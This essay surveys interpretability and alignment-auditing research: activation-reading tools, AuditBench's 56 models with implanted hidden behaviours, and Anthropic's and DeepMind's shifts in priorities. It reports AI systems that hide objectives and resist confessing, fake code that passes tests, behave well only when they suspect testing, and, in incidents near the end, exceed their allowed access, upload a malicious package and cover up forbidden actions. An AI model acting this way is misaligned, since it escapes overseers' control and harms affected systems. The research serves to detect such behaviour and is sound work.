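The score compares this error with the error from always guessing the average activation. That guess scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. Before the main training, both copies learn from Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the texts that produced the activations, which brings the score to 0.3–0.4. The main training raises it to 0.6–0.8. In early experiments without the summaries, some verbalizers began to write garbled text while the score kept rising. A high score therefore shows that the reconstructor can use a description, but doesn't show that the description is true or readable.

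Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for a private code between the two copies by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to lie in the descriptions' ordinary meaning. They also edited descriptions to test the effect on the model. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet with "rabbit", the description of its activation mentioned rabbits. The researchers changed this to "mouse", converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model. It then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" about half the time, which connects the description with the model's behaviour, though some attempts produced odd verse.

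The descriptions still contain false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Broad statements about a text's subject were more reliable than specific ones, and a statement was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Deleting true statements harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual statements. The rate of false statements did not fall with training.

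Readers can check a statement about the text against the text, but they have no such check for a statement about what the model believes. The verbalizer is a language model too, and could infer a plausible belief from a few cues. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to test such statements indirectly, by looking in the descriptions for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. The signs became more common when they pushed the model's activations towards that suspicion, and tended to become rarer when they made the test questions more realistic. In seven kinds of test, the signs appeared in more than 5 percent of transcripts, although the model never expressed the suspicion in writing. This suggests that the descriptions can recover some of what stated reasoning omits, but the percentages do not measure how strongly the model suspects a test.

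### Comparison with reading the transcript

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested whether either tool helps explain behaviour in ordinary use. Their program searches conversations for unexpected behaviour and edits the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 attempts. After the program renamed the inputs to a and b, the error occurred in only one of 30 attempts, so the original names had caused most of the errors.

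A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, then predicted whether a proposed edit would change a behaviour. It saw the conversation and, in some conditions, could also consult an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or the learned features of a sparse autoencoder. None of the three improved its predictions over reading the conversation alone. The result was the same when models from two other companies made the predictions.

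The tools usually described both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. For edits that changed the behaviour, the autoencoder's text explicitly stated that the feature caused the behaviour only 0.6 percent of the time. An activation may show that the model is representing the names "max" and "min" without showing that they produce the error. Earlier successes mostly involved planted secrets, which stand out because they are unrelated to the conversation.

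Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend their tool mainly for suggesting hypotheses. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the tool's descriptions referred to Russian long before the reply began. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which the prompts had been translated into English but the responses had not. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues reply that Opus could guess the cause in each of the published examples from a description of the behaviour alone. However, their own test did not let the predictor intervene on the model, and it covered only behaviours that a change of prompt can explain. Overseers most need these tools when they cannot check an explanation by changing the prompt.

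### Whether readers can detect unfaithful text

People often assume that an explanation describes how a model reached its answer. In interviews for *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), many participants, especially those who knew little about language models, thought ChatGPT's explanations were at least somewhat faithful.

For a master's thesis at LUT University in Finland, *Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning*, Aziz (2026) asked eight people to rate explanations of 100 hate-speech classifications. Their ratings of faithfulness had almost no correlation (below 0.03) with the thesis's measure of it, and their trust hardly fell when the classification was wrong. But the measure compared explanations with the words that human annotators had marked as reasons, and a classifier may use other words. The thesis therefore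 shows that participants could not recognise agreement with the annotators, but not whether they could recognise agreement with the classifier's computation.

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, used a better standard and reached a similar result. They measured which steps in a model's reasoning text affected later steps, then asked people to identify them. Participants were right 29 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Even on questions where people largely agreed, the majority answer was right only 42 percent of the time. Similarly, in an earlier experiment by Sharma and colleagues, readers who saw explanations one at a time trusted unfaithful ones as much as genuine ones.

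Readers may still be able to tell whether an answer is correct. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) describes a study in which 125 people, split into five groups, saw difficult science and mathematics problems with a model's answers, half of which were wrong. The table shows how many answers each group accepted, calculated from the paper's accuracy figures.

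| What participants saw with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| The model's full reasoning text | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of that text | 65% | 52% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Showing people arguments on both sides was the only addition that clearly made them less likely to accept wrong answers. Palod and colleagues conclude that nothing else helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. However, the group shown the full reasoning text had the same overall accuracy as the group shown both sides, 60.4 percent, compared with 53.8 percent for the group shown only answers. With about 200 judgements per group, the margin of error on such differences is roughly 10 points, so the experiment cannot establish which format is best.

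Evidence also suggests that people benefit from explanations whose faithfulness they cannot judge. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), human participants predicted a model's answers to changed questions more accurately after reading its explanations, and became more confident. The benefit varied with how the questions were changed.

An overseer who can run the model can test an explanation instead of judging it by reading. If the explanation attributes a coding error to the names of the inputs, the overseer can rename them and run the model again. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues' program runs 5 to 15 such experiments in a full investigation, at a cost of about one or two dollars.

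## Auditing a model with a hidden objective

An overseer who can rerun a model can test an explanation of its behaviour, but someone must first notice behaviour that needs explaining. An alignment audit is a search for goals and habits that a model's developer did not intend. Researchers can measure how well audits work by training a flaw into a model, telling the auditors nothing about it and counting how often they find it. Because the researchers know what the flaw is, these experiments are the most direct test of whether a tool helps an overseer find flaws.

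### Anthropic's 2025 experiment

In 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a language model a hidden objective, which the research round-up *AI Safety at the Frontier* calls reward-model sycophancy. A reward model is a network that scores a language model's answers during training, in place of human raters, and its scores can have quirks. If it overrated numbered lists, for example, a sycophantic model would write them to earn a high score even when users wanted something else.

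The researchers implanted the objective using synthetic documents, invented texts that describe a behaviour instead of demonstrating it. They also trained the model to resist attempts to make it reveal the objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing anything about the objective, and three identified it.

Several kinds of evidence can expose a hidden objective. Marks and colleagues questioned the model in two ways that don't require reading its activations. They had it write the user's next message instead of its own reply, and they dropped the chat format and had it continue raw text. Both methods may reveal things the model has learned to hide only when it answers as the assistant. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that sparse autoencoders, which re-express activations as learned features, have also helped researchers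 extract a hidden goal. The training data can also expose the objective, much more easily if they contain texts that describe it.

We can learn little about what each source contributed from a score of three teams out of four, because four teams are too few to compare tools and a team that has learned the answer can't repeat the search. Bricken and colleagues therefore replaced the human auditors with AI agents, which can start over as often as needed.

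Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later gave such agents natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into text, to audit the same model. These agents were better than the baselines at finding the root cause of the model's behaviour. They could also succeed without the training data that had created the objective, which earlier work on this model had not managed. The autoencoder had not seen that data either. This is good evidence that reading activations can help in an audit, because the agents could not look up the answer in the training documents. But the evidence comes from one model, and tools that work on one kind of model can fail on another.

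### AuditBench's 56 models

To compare tools more widely in *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some versions flatter every user, and others subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions. A third group, when given an impossible programming problem, writes code that only reproduces the expected test results and presents it as a complete solution.

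The researchers implanted each behaviour in two ways. One set of models learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other set learned from 40,000 synthetic documents about fictional tests in which the assistant had shown the behaviour. The models often confessed when asked, so the researchers also trained them against confessing. A milder version used conversations from which another model had removed the confessions. A stronger version also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid.

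The investigator was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always talk to the model, and in most configurations it had one extra tool. In each search, it wrote 25,000 tokens and then named ten behaviours that the model might be hiding. The search succeeded if any of the ten was right. This standard is lenient because a real auditor would still have to work out which of the ten to believe. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 searches for each model and each of 13 tool configurations, about 11,600 in all. The table gives the overall success rates they report.

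| What the investigator had besides conversation | Success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text completion, with prompts written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's turn, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the reply, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of those three without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from an automated auditing program, Petri | 30.9% |
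| Activations steered towards honesty | 22.3% |

Conversation alone succeeded in about a third of the searches, partly because habits such as flattery show up in ordinary replies. The three best tools don't read activations either, though they require more control over the input than a chat window gives. They were useless when the investigator had to think of its own prompts, but worked when a helper model wrote many varied prompts, ran them and returned the results.

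Text completion, the winning tool, probably owes much of its success to leaked training data. It found the behaviour in 86.6 percent of searches on document-trained models with the milder training against confession, and in 82.6 percent with the stronger training. Its overall rate was 58.0 percent, so it must have averaged only about 31 percent on the models trained on conversations. The document-trained models were trained on raw text, so when the tool has them continue raw text, they may produce something like their training documents. A developer's model might have acquired an unwanted behaviour without being trained on any description of it, in which case there would be no description to leak.

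### What access to activations added

Five of the tools read or altered activations. They were an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder, two kinds of steering (which adds a chosen vector to the activations), and the logit lens, which converts activations from a middle layer directly into likely next words.

On document-trained models with the milder training, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. Honesty steering did 11 points worse than conversation alone, so the other four tools must have averaged about 51 percent. The two best were the oracle and a steering vector derived from openings that had drawn confessions. On conversation-trained models, the average barely changed, at about 34 percent. After the stronger training against confession, investigators with internal tools did 3.5 to 3.8 points worse than those without them.

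Some of the gain may be specific to the models on which the researchers developed their tools. They adjusted the tools on 12 models, all with the milder training, and half of these belonged to the only group in which internal tools clearly helped. One of the paper's two showcase examples, a model sceptical about laws to regulate AI, comes from this development set. Investigators discovered its scepticism in 1 of 16 searches by conversation and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features for regulation and AI governance prompted them to ask about policy. They discovered it in 14 searches with the oracle and in 15 with two of the tools that don't use activations.

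None of the internal tools helped with a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. The autoencoder, the oracle and the logit lens all used activations from 50 general prompts, in which the behaviour probably never occurred. Having the model write the user's turn revealed the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 searches with the milder training, because the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic.

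Other studies show more benefit from internal access. Minder and colleagues gave an agent a model's activations from before and after fine-tuning, and the agent inferred the subject of the fine-tuning much more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. In an auditing game run by Taylor and colleagues, access to inputs and outputs alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. But Minder and colleagues' result suggests that implanted flaws may be unusually easy to find, since narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model's activations. A flaw that develops throughout training may leave no such trace.

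### Accurate evidence that investigators did not use

A tool can produce accurate evidence without helping the investigator reach the right conclusion. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, and their transcripts suggest several reasons for it.

Investigators never tried unaided text completion, a useful tool, in two thirds of the searches where it was available. They also used tools timidly, for instance by making a reply begin with words that the model would probably have chosen anyway.

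In other searches, investigators let the tool direct their work. Petri had already put each model through 106 scenarios, and investigators could read its 50 most suspicious transcripts. Those who read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as investigators without them, and half of them used their questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. They found the model that defers to users in 41 of 64 searches, compared with 17 by conversation alone, but they found the model that withholds information to protect animals in only 37, compared with 60. Honesty steering hurt the searches more, because steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have.

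The hardest step was turning a clue into a hypothesis. For the model that faked its programming solutions, the autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This feature was close to the hidden behaviour, but the investigators then asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. Petri's summaries described another model growing more enthusiastic during a conversation, and investigators mistook this for sycophancy.

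Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a stronger investigator might make better use of the same evidence. But people have similar trouble. Readers of temporal-logic rules overlooked the losing route even though they had the complete rule in front of them. An explanation's accuracy score therefore overstates its usefulness if the user must also decide what to ask next.

Human judgement may still help where automated agents fail. The January 2026 edition of *AI Safety at the Frontier* describes audits that caught overtly sabotaging models only when people read the transcripts. Agents working alone missed the subtle cases.

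### Google DeepMind's turn to practical problems

On 1 December 2025 Nanda and colleagues, who work on interpretability at Google DeepMind, announced that they had stopped trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely, partly because of their experience with sparse autoencoders. The team had worked on these for much of 2024, hoping to produce a readable version of any activation, and had judged progress by how accurately a few active features could reproduce the original activation. The error fell but never approached zero, and nobody knew how low it needed to be for any particular purpose.

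Comparing autoencoders with simpler methods on definite tasks taught them more. Consider a monitor for harmful intent in users' messages. A simple probe computes

score = w · h + b,

where h is an activation and the weights w and the constant b come from labelled examples, and it flags messages with a high score. The alternative first converts h into learned features and bases the score on only a few of them. Nanda and colleagues had predicted that a classifier people could read would be more robust, so the autoencoder version should hold up better on unfamiliar kinds of text. By and large it did not. Autoencoders also gave poor results at making models forget selected knowledge.

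The team concluded that autoencoders are good at finding things nobody was looking for, but that for a known target it is better to collect examples and train a simple probe. Such probes have since proved useful in practice. *AI Safety at the Frontier* reports that combining them with larger classifiers can greatly reduce the cost of monitoring for misuse and also reduce errors.

The team's main example of the practical approach was an audit at Anthropic. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0 percent. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Interpretability researchers built a steering vector for test awareness from one pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the model's activations. Misaligned behaviour then appeared about 8 percent of the time.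 Despite years of work on autoencoders, they did no better than this vector.

The steering vector didn't explain how the model recognised a test, and the audit didn't require it to. But steering can have serious side effects, such as the false confessions that honesty steering produced in AuditBench. Nanda and colleagues describe a core difficulty in verifying that a change in behaviour really comes from the model being less aware that it is being tested.

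The team now chooses a goal related to the safety of advanced AI and a proxy task. The proxy task is a measurable problem on today's models that should track progress towards the goal, such as finding the hidden objective of a specially trained model. Researchers start with the simplest methods, such as prompting the model or reading its written reasoning, and develop new ones only when those fail.

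Nanda and colleagues still call complete reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and don't ask others to stop pursuing it. In his introduction to an interview, Wiblin reports Nanda's blunter view that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead".

### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team, which produced the attribution graphs, announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's main aim had been to understand models fully by breaking them into readable components. Over the past year, the team has moved towards work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It still does basic research on how models think and generalise.

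One reason for the change is that written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what a model is doing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic also needs to explain actual misconduct by its models, including attacks on real computer systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Investigating such misconduct often depends on knowing what the model was "thinking" at the time.

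Because written reasoning may reveal less in future, Lindsey considers it more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that inspect activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had already used text readings of activations in pre-release audits. For Claude Mythos Preview, the readings revealed thoughts about grading that the model had not written down during training.

False alarms would limit the use of such readings for monitoring. *AI Safety at the Frontier* reports a noise level of 4 percent on ordinary use when testing whether a model suspects it is being tested. A monitor with a 4 percent false-alarm rate would flag 40,000 of every million harmless conversations. That is tolerable if flagged conversations only get a closer look, but not if each flag blocks a user.

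### The case for complete mechanisms, and the replies

Practical tools can miss behaviour that nobody thought to test for. In 2026 Anthropic investigated four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security exercises. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software repository, while repeatedly writing that its surroundings were simulated.

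Audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. Anthropic had never tried a test that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. It has added such tests, but thinks other gaps are likely. A newer monitor that reads models' written reasoning would also have missed the PyPI incident, because it too accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. A complete account of the model's mechanisms would, in principle, cover situations that no tester had imagined.

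The practical reply is that no such account is available. Researchers still can't explain ARC's 432-parameter AlgZoo network well enough to estimate its accuracy. Nanda and colleagues list further obstacles in large models, such as other parts compensating when one is disabled, as GPT-2's backup heads did. They also note that practical work can include open-ended discovery. Auditors did not suspect faulty translations in the training data until Russian kept coming up in text readings of Claude Opus 4.6.

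Discovery tools answer only part of the objection, because they give no estimate of what they have missed. Even after the PyPI incident, when investigators knew exactly where to look, activations gave only weak evidence that the model's statements differed from its internal state. Rerunning the model on edited transcripts was more informative. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions until the evidence was unambiguous, when it stopped. Anthropic also believes that proper isolation from the internet, which doesn't require understanding the model, would have prevented all four incidents.

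Measurable tasks can also reward the wrong thing. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that responds only to explicit admissions such as "I should lie now", which could do very well on a benchmark but miss a model that deceives strategically. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this problem affects the whole field. Methods that study internals take a lot of resources, yet researchers judge them against less demanding methods that don't, so the work that survives is whatever beat those baselines, whether or not it led to understanding. The essay faults natural language autoencoders because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a statement, and because the text may contain made-up thoughts of the kind an overseer wants to monitor.

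Nanda and colleagues reply that researchers should keep looking for flaws in their own measures and replace any that stop tracking the real goal. They add that a task can test understanding itself. For example, if one direction in a model's activations controls its refusals, removing that direction should make the model comply with requests it would normally refuse. The older style of research had the same weakness, since it used how accurately an autoencoder reproduces activations as a stand-in for understanding. AuditBench supports this reply. Its researchers developed their tools with a quick automatic check of whether the output was informative, but they had to run full investigations to learn that informative output often failed to help.

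In a broader objection, one commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that curiosity drives the most important discoveries, and that Newton and Darwin could not have planned theirs around expected benefits within ten years. Another answers that the "vast, vast majority" of progress comes from modest improvements, and that these could reduce the risks from AI substantially even if nobody understands intelligence from first principles. A third points out that curiosity also drove much of the progress that made AI dangerous. Examples of famous discoveries can't settle how a field should divide its effort, because they leave out the curiosity-driven work that led nowhere.

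The dispute also depends on how hard the complete task is. Cammarata believes researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. He proposes using AI agents to study how data flow through a network's own neurons and to run experiments on a scale people could not manage. If he is right, some of the obstacles that led Google DeepMind's team to change course are smaller than it thought. Nanda and colleagues would judge this programme, like any other, by its results on tasks. AuditBench contains a suitable task. On conversation-trained models with the stronger training against confession, no tool has yet improved on plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.
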